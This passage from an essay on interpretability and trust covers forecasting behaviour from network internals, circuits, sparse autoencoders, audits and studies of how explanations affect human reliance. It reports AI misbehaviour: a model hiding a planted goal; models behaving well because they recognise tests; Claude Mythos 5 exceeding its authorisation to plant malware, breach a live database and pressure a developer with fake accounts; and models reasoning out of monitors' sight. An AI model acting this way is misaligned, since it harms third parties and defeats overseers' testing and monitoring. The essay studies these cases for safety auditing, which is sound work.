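Li and colleagues knew that a nesting head was a good sign only because they had tested many networks on the new strings. A reviewer with a single network might find the same head and not know whether such heads go with nesting 96% of the time or 60%. Training hundreds of copies takes little compute when each has at most 153,000 parameters, as these did, but few developers could afford to do it for a large model.

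The researchers also knew which rules to consider. They looked for heads that tracked bad nesting because nesting was one of the two candidates. The 18 networks with the shortcut show how such a plan can fail when there is a third possibility. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely come with a list of candidate rules. A reviewer who has a list and can write inputs that distinguish the rules can run the network on those inputs instead of examining its internals. Forecasts from internals would be most valuable where that isn't possible, but in those cases nobody can check the forecast beforehand.

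An internal feature that predicts how one group of networks handles new inputs may not do so for another group. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small transformers that sort lists in either one stage or two. With a single head per layer, the one-stage networks failed on long lists and the two-stage networks didn't, so the algorithm was a good predictor of whether a network could sort them. With two heads and two layers, the networks handled long lists whichever algorithm they used. A reviewer who applied the first result to these networks would have wrongly rejected the one-stage ones.

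*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares two networks with the same design but different random starting points. One used heads in its first layer to look up information. The other used the same heads and some in later layers, and scored 0.66 on out-of-distribution tests, compared with 0.33 for the first. With only two networks, the link between using later layers and scoring higher could easily be a coincidence.

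### Forecasting single answers

Researchers can make forecasts about one model without training hundreds of others. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion parameters, and tried to tell which of its answers were right.

One task was to say whether an item's price fell within a given range. Earlier research had identified the intermediate steps, such as checking the price against the lower limit, so the researchers could locate the part of the model's internals that carried each result. They assessed the model's answer to a new question by copying that part from its processing of the new question into its processing of several familiar ones. If the answers to the familiar questions changed as the copied result required, the model had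 probably worked out the new question properly.

Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. On the lira questions, the researchers' method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. The researchers also trained a detector on the model's internals at the last word of the prompt, without checking whether those internals affected the answer. It scored 96% on dollar questions and 63% on lira questions.

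Huang and colleagues' method came first in eight of ten such tests. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, it did no better than the model's confidence. Those questions cover so many subjects that nobody knows much about the steps involved in answering them. These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, who found that a pattern could help to identify a type of network without causing its behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to the same network, and knowing which parts produce the answer seems to help a great deal with that. In both studies, the forecasters already knew a lot about how a network could solve the task.

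### Explanations of mistakes

Many researchers explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of components that can produce the behaviour when the rest are disabled. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits also reproduce a network's mistakes. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave the ball to".

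The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. Overall agreement can still be high because mistakes are rare. In one test, the model made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts. A circuit that matched 99.5% of its correct answers and 15% of its mistakes would agree with it 98.8% of the time, but would fail to explain most of the mistakes, which are the cases a safety reviewer cares about.

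Zhang and colleagues added 63 omitted pieces to a well-known circuit, each a particular head acting at a particular position. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75% of mistakes, up from 14%, with almost no loss on correct answers. They chose the pieces by searching for ones that reproduced known mistakes, so the method can help explain a kind of failure that people have already seen. The new prompts were the same type as the old ones, so it's unclear how the larger circuit would do on other types of sentences.

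Other work from 2026 suggests that circuits often don't hold on new inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one version of a task can match the same model poorly on another version. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), even swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change which circuit a method finds. The paper proposes a method with stability guarantees and reports that the resulting circuits do better on out-of-distribution data.

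### Prediction as a standard

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour on new inputs. They rated four common families of methods and found that none met all three standards. They rated attention patterns as failing all three, which seems too harsh given that Li and colleagues used them to make forecasts well above chance.

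In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call out-of-distribution behaviour a "natural stress test" for explanations. If an explanation describes a real mechanism, it should still predict what the network does after researchers change the data in ways that break the competing shortcuts. The paper cites Li and colleagues' experiment with approval, but the endorsement isn't independent because Naomi Saphra is an author of both papers.

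Li and colleagues treat a pattern as a useful part of a scientific model if it forecasts behaviour. Biderman and colleagues do not think prediction is enough. They want a theory of why training produces that behaviour, and regard a predictor that explains nothing as another success that nobody understands. The sorting networks support Biderman and colleagues' view, since someone who knew why the one-stage algorithm failed with a single head might have foreseen that adding a second would make it work.

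A competition announced in July 2026 and described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) will test such forecasts on much stronger models. Entrants receive a mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must judge whether the model would still succeed if the problem were changed, for example by giving a triangle different side lengths. They can study both the model's behaviour and its internals.

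The organisers tried two simple methods on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. A detector that used the model's internals at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, with a spread of 7.5 points between test runs, so it may have been little better than guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it worked through the problem was right 69% of the time.

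## What the internals of large language models can show a safety reviewer

A reviewer can read the whole of a four-leaf decision tree in four lines, but a large language model has no equivalent summary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts can run to many thousands of tokens. The model's billions of parameters determine its response to every prompt, but nobody can work out those responses by reading the parameters, and by Rao's theorem a short description of the model may have to be wrong somewhere. So researchers usually run the model on some text and study its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process that text.

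Each of these numbers is called a neuron. Neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because many seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the concepts interfere with each other very little.

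### Breaking activity into features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this idea to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. They call the directions on this list features, here meaning concepts inside the model, not facts about a loan applicant.

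If x stands for the activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates them as

x̂ = b + f1d1 + f2d2 + ... + fndn

Here b is a constant, d1 to dn are the directions (each of length 1), and f1 to fn are the features' strengths, which are never negative. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fn)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

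Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, and the list has features for bridges in the direction (1, 0), sarcasm in the direction (0, 1) and coding errors in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activations (0.6, 0.8) could then mean 0.6 of "bridge" plus 0.8 of "sarcasm", or 1 of "coding error". Both descriptions are exact, but their total strengths are 1.4 and 1, so the penalty favours "coding error". If the model was representing a sarcastic remark about a bridge, that description will mislead the reader. As with the two temperature sensors, both descriptions fit the data equally well, and the choice between them came from the training method.

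The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had 33,554,432 features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It covered only the middle layer of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to neuroscience. To check such labels, the researchers asked a different model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each label matched the text that activated its feature. They also used steering, which means changing a feature's strength while the model is running, to see whether Claude 3 Sonnet's output changed in a way that fitted the label. Some of the features seemed relevant to safety, including ones for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code.

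### What the catalogue leaves out

The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Variance is also a poor measure of importance. In the small bracket networks, differences that accounted for little of the variance mattered on harder strings.

A more demanding check is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer with the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

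In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Most of these may be useless leftovers from training, but the sample is too small to distinguish useless features from very rare ones. A feature that becomes active on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of never becoming active in the sample.

That still leaves about 12 million features. At one minute each, a person would need roughly a hundred working years to look at them all. Language models can label them much faster, but then the reviewer has to rely on those labels. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts need larger autoencoders to get their own features. Obscure knowledge is therefore most likely to lack a feature, and it may be what a reviewer is worried about.

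Even a complete list of active features wouldn't show what the model does with them. If features for medicine, dosage and children are active, the model might be about to warn a parent about an overdose or to recommend one. With a GAM, the reader only has to add up the curves, but a language model's later layers combine features in ways that depend on the other features and the other tokens. Tracing these combinations would require autoencoders at several layers, which Bushnaq notes could degrade the model's performance further. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

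### The hope for a "test set for safety"

Developers normally judge a model on a test set of examples they kept out of training. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" and show whether a model that seems safe during training will be safe in use. Its findings would then have to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and the researchers report two observations that made them somewhat optimistic about this.

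The autoencoders learned only from text, yet the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. Features also often responded both to concrete examples of something and to general discussion of it. For instance, a feature for security flaws was active on flawed code and on prose about such flaws. An autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger might therefore recognise the danger itself when it first appears.

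The paper rightly warns against inferring too much from this. Pictures were new to the autoencoder, but Claude 3 Sonnet could already process them. The first observation therefore shows that a label can carry over to a kind of input that is new to the autoencoder, but not that the model will behave well on a kind that is new to the model.

A deception feature may respond to discussions of deception as well as to deception itself, so a reviewer who sees it activate can't tell whether the model is deceiving somebody or summarising a novel about a con man. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

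Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested more directly whether a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with inputs unlike its training data because people could understand it. They expected that it would, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prediction was mostly false.

### Finding a planted goal

Internal evidence has been more useful in audits, where investigators look for a particular problem or try to explain one. In March 2025, researchers reported training a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it. Four teams then tried to identify the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

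According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the researchers then compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the answer. Searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best. But keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to look for, and the concept scores for images had the same weakness.

The contest doesn't show how much the internals helped by themselves, because the three successful teams also had the training data. It also doesn't show that the model's outputs could never have revealed the goal. One of the promising techniques in the later comparison used only outputs, getting the model to write as a different character that had the same knowledge but was less inclined to hide it.

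According to the newsletter, the goal was probably easier to trace than a natural one would be, because the researchers had taught it with specially written documents. A natural goal might come from many small influences spread across the training data.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers ran their usual tests for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developers intended. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the new model was much better at recognising that it was in a test, and it then chose the most ethical action available.

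Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded by steering. They had a direction v in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test, and they subtracted some multiple c of it while the model ran:

steered activations = x − cv

A common way to find the direction associated with a property is to average the activations on texts that have the property and subtract the average on texts that don't. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when its recognition of tests was partly suppressed.

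The researchers still measured misbehaviour by looking at what the model did. Access to its internals let them change the conditions of the test, which didn't require anything close to a full understanding of the model. Without that access, they would have had a perfect score and no easy way to find out how reliable it was.

Tests like these put models in unusually tempting situations, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The rate on the same tests might have been higher if the steering had removed all of the effect instead of part of it. But interfering with activations can itself make a model behave strangely, so researchers need to check what happens when they subtract an unrelated direction.

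### Explaining an incident

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The incident that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was told to hack a fictional company and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

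The model's written reasoning repeatedly called all this a simulation. In July, Anthropic had taken such statements at face value and said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. Its investigators had by then used several other methods:

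| Method | Result for Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Read its reasoning during the incident | It clearly identified evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions |
| Show separate copies the same evidence, one piece at a time | They judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems |
| Pause the transcript and ask about real harm | It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, or 27% if told that the answer was private |
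| Add signs that the internet was real, then rerun the model | At one point, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, with no significant change in its actions |
| Read its activations | Weak signs that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it |

When the investigators inserted an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model never made the upload by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing.

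The investigators read the activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of text meant to explain them. A "template lens" measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come just before a given word. For example, while the model was writing that everything was simulated, an investigator could use the lens to check whether its activations resembled those that usually come before "real". Anthropic treats a finding as meaningful evidence when both tools point to similar concepts.

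The paragraphs from a natural language autoencoder are post hoc explanations, although they look like a direct view of the model's thoughts, and Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay from 2026, adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

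In this case, methods that used only the model's outputs provided most of the evidence. The contrast between 1% and 79% is much more persuasive than a weak signal from the activations. Still, evidence from the activations doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly or accurately, which the investigators doubted it was doing. None of the methods revealed a single root cause in the model's training.

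### Why reviewers increasingly want to look inside

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning depends on the model writing down the important parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

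Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tried newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions about the real world from these rates.

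The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced a similar problem. During one of its evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. It also reports that they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being evaluated.

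Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test but different behaviour outside it. More tests that the models can recognise won't settle the question. Suppressing the recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, might provide some evidence. If a newer model behaved just as well after the suppression, better training would become the more plausible explanation.

### Two laboratories change course

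Researchers in mechanistic interpretability once hoped to reverse-engineer a network completely, which would have given safety reviewers something like a much longer version of the lender's four lines. By 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had largely given up on that goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

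In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and use whatever method works, whether or not it involves reverse-engineering.

Part of their reason is that AI's rapid progress has created new opportunities and problems. They also found that the field's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed a long way off.

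One group of researchers spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and learned how easily researchers can fool themselves. They now think they should have measured progress differently. They could show that a new design reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but they couldn't say how small the error had to be before the features were good enough for any particular purpose.

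Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective task where success would convince researchers that they had made progress towards their real goal. Suppressing a model's recognition of tests is one example. The disappointing classifiers were another, and the researchers say they learned far more from such tasks than from measuring reconstruction. They also tried using sparse autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, with similarly poor results.

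Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and explaining how these work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

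Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the need for interpretability. As models write down less of their reasoning, their developers need other ways to monitor them. Incidents like the one with Mythos 5 also need investigation, and investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and may change behaviour only in narrow contexts, so the team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model.

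### The case for understanding the whole network

Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and they don't call it useless or say it should stop. Some readers still think they have given up too much. One commenter on their post argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. This is a fair argument for funding some ambitious research, but it is less useful to a reviewer who has to decide about a model this year.

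*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by its score on practical tasks, because this compares it with methods that skip the work of looking inside a model. It argues that the projects that survive will be those that score well, which may not be those that produce understanding.

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that networks may be easier to read than most researchers thought. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined InceptionV1, an image model from that early work in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

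In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, by its most lenient measure.

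Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated functions only because they develop by branching out from one concept to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed concepts arbitrarily.

If this is right, it would remove one of the main weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Neurons are part of the model itself, so studying them doesn't rely on an approximate copy that leaves out some of the activity. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the idea during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it.

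But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and how much weight researchers give to weak activity. In a model with a million neurons, 3% would still be 30,000. Labeling every neuron would not by itself explain how they work together, although Cammarata also wants researchers to study the connections between neurons directly.

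### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A reviewer can use an unreliable tool to find problems in a model, because she can check each lead by running the model. But she can't show that the model has no problem unless she knows that her tools would have found one.

Current tools can't show that a model isn't deceiving just because its deception feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues checked that a concept was present when its feature was active, and that changing the feature changed the output. To rule out deception, a reviewer would instead need to know that the deception feature is active whenever the model deceives. The model might represent some kinds of deception with a feature that nobody has labelled, or in the part of its activity that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.

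Activations also exist only while a model is processing something. A reviewer can see from a GAM's curve what will happen to an applicant with an income of $500,000 even if nobody has entered one, but she can't read a language model's activations on a situation she hasn't thought of. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company says it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. A better tool for reading activations would not have helped unless somebody had also thought of a situation that brought out the problem.

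*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's complexity to give the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability. A clean audit can still be evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and her audit misses a quarter of such goals but never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

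(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

If the audit misses 80% of hidden goals, the chance falls only to about 8%. The value of a clean result depends heavily on the miss rate, and nobody knows that rate for goals that arise by accident. Developers can estimate it by planting goals in many models and counting how many the auditors find, but the estimate is reliable only if accidental goals are about as easy to find as planted ones.

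## Whether seeing a model makes trust in it warranted

Most people who use a model never audit it. A loan officer sees a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide whether to follow it. Supporters of readable models think that seeing how the model works gives her good reason to trust it. That is true only if seeing it raises her trust when the model deserves it and lowers it when the model doesn't.

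### How much explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring that correlation shows that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". They found 1,305 records and kept 90, mainly because the others didn't report the necessary statistics or used incorrect methods. The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average correlation. The studies differed so much that the true correlation in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.37. Only 25 of the 90 used inherently interpretable models, and Atf and Lewis don't give a separate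 result for those.

Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation therefore reflects how people felt about the models and doesn't measure whether the models were good. A doctor who trusts a bad model more after reading its explanation raises the correlation as much as one who rightly comes to trust a good model. A perfect explanation would raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones, so across a mixture of the two it might produce no correlation.

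People also have other reasons for trusting a system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers rather than a company had made it.

### Equal trust, different decisions

Suppose two loan officers, Maya and Tom, each make 100 decisions with the help of a model that is right 80 times. Both rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7.

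| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Total followed | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 92 |

Maya follows 80% of the model's correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones, so she isn't telling them apart. She would have made 12 more correct decisions by following the model every time. Tom overrules the model as often as Maya does, but mostly when it is wrong. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often each follows the model would reveal this difference.

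Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. In most of them, people decided once before seeing the model's advice and again afterwards. Without the first decision, researchers can't tell whether someone followed the advice or would have made the same choice anyway. Ten of the studies used this pair of measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the person switched.
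- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the person didn't switch.

Suppose Tom's first decision was wrong in 20 of the 80 cases where the model was right, and he switched in 16 of them. His relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 0.8. His first decision was right in 18 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong, and he kept it in 16 of them. His relative self-reliance is 16/18, or 0.89. Alone, Tom would have made 78 correct decisions and the model 80, but together they made 92.

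### A conversation about loans

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used both measures in an experiment with 306 people. For each of ten loan applications, participants made a decision, saw a model's recommendation, and could then change their decision. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendations. A second could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third got the same explanations by choosing questions in a scripted conversation. A fourth had the same conversation, with added prompts to examine the facts they had relied on in their first decision. The last group could ask a language model anything.

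| What participants had | Correct final decisions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Conversation about their own reasons | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Conversation with a language model | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The explanations made people more willing to give up their own decisions, whether those were right or wrong. Among people who had been right at first and then received wrong advice, those using the language model kept their decision 11% of the time, compared with 57% of those without explanations. The scripted conversation helped people accept good advice. But the gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant.

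Most of this would not have shown up in questionnaires. The groups didn't differ significantly in their general trust or in how reliable they thought the system was, but people with the dashboard or either scripted conversation found the system more understandable and predictable. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than one does. The language-model group fits that description because its members were the worst at naming the features that mattered most to the model.

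With a 70% accurate model and ten applications, each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the self-reliance figures are rough. The explanations combined partial dependence plots, a global method, with several local methods, so the experiment can't show which of them made people defer.

Experiments in two 2026 papers produced similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing a model's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that explanations increased reliance on the model mostly when it was wrong.

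*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when people saw only an overall recommendation to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of data. But the model was right in 75% of the trials, so people could raise their score just by following it more often, and someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

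Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) offer a reason for these results in *To Trust or to Think*. On their account, people form a general impression of the system's competence because checking every explanation takes effort. They treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations even when the model was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions in which explanations had shown no clear effect on overall accuracy. It found that explanations improved people's decisions when the model was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

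In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether the content of an explanation matters. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some saw a model's guess with a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced it. Others saw the same guess with a map from a flawed model, or with a random map that highlighted the background.

People who had no help were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw only the model's guess were wrong by 8.4. The average errors with the genuine, flawed and random maps were 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years, which didn't differ significantly. Bad maps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, although the experiment couldn't rule out a modest effect. People rated how clear and reasonable the explanations were, and gave even the random maps 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for the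 genuine ones. One participant noticed that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

This supports only half of the competence theory. People seem to have paid little attention to what the maps showed, but the maps also didn't significantly increase their trust. Introducing the model as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, worked about as well as showing the genuine maps.

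In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against using post hoc explanations to build trust. They cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, with no useful information, about as much as real ones. In another study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, though this doesn't mean that they did any harm. Afroogh and colleagues criticise only post hoc explanations, and they accept that a readable model provides a faithful explanation of how it works.

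### Whether global views do better

Most of these experiments tested local explanations. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared local and global explanations in two preregistered experiments with 1,511 people. Participants predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing a model's. Some saw which facts most affected the model's predictions overall (a global explanation), some saw which most affected its prediction for that couple (a local one), and others saw neither.

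Neither kind of explanation reliably made people move closer to the model's predictions. Telling people the real outcome for each couple afterward had a larger and more consistent effect, but it barely improved their accuracy. Some people overshot the model's prediction, for example by moving from 40% to 70% after seeing a prediction of 60%. Others moved away from the prediction, often because following the model had made an earlier answer worse.

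A ranking of the most important facts shows much less than the whole model. In the apartment experiments, however, people saw a complete formula and still failed to overrule its worst mistakes. A trained loan officer with a four-leaf decision tree and plenty of time might do better.

### Making people stop and think

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people examine the advice instead of relying on a general impression. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, aided by suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

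These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that chooses software by how much its staff like it may choose a design that reduces over-reliance least.

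Raees and Papangelis found improvements from second opinions and from designs that demand more thought, but no effect from explanations based on examples or important features. The participants were novices in 20 of their 22 studies, so professionals might respond differently.

Another approach is to tell people when a model tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends short descriptions that help people decide whether to overrule a model and what to do instead. For instance, the lender could tell its officers that the model overestimates repayment by people with new businesses. Officers can use this description without knowing anything about the model's curves.

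### Shen's case against requiring interpretability

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that knowing how a model behaves is what matters, and that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen starts with a contract, which says what the model must do, for what kinds of input, and what counts as success. The question is then how likely the model is to fulfil the contract, given the available evidence:

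P(the model fulfils the contract | behavior certificates)

A behavior certificate is a conclusion about a model's behaviour paired with evidence for it. The evidence can come from a test on held-out data, a mathematical proof, or a look inside the model. In Shen's example, an analysis finds that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by detecting spoons, which suggests that it will fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon. Shen would grade certificates on how correct, relevant and understandable they are. A proof might get top marks for correctness but low ones for relevance if it concerns a property that users don't care about.

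Shen also distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- Level 0: people don't know that the model exists.
- Level 1: they know about it but can run it only in limited ways.
- Level 2: they can run it on anything they like but can't see inside.
- Level 3: they can run it freely and also understand how it works.

With level 2 access, a person can try the model on whatever the contract covers, so Shen concludes that trust doesn't require level 3. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Conversely, someone who could read a complicated model but not run it would have a poor basis for trust, and even programmers who have read their code carefully still test it.

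Shen makes an exception only when both the model and the contract are simple, in which case reading the model can be enough. The lender's four-leaf tree qualifies. Anyone who can read the tree can also run it by hand, so there is no difference between level 2 and level 3 for this tree.

### What running the model can't settle

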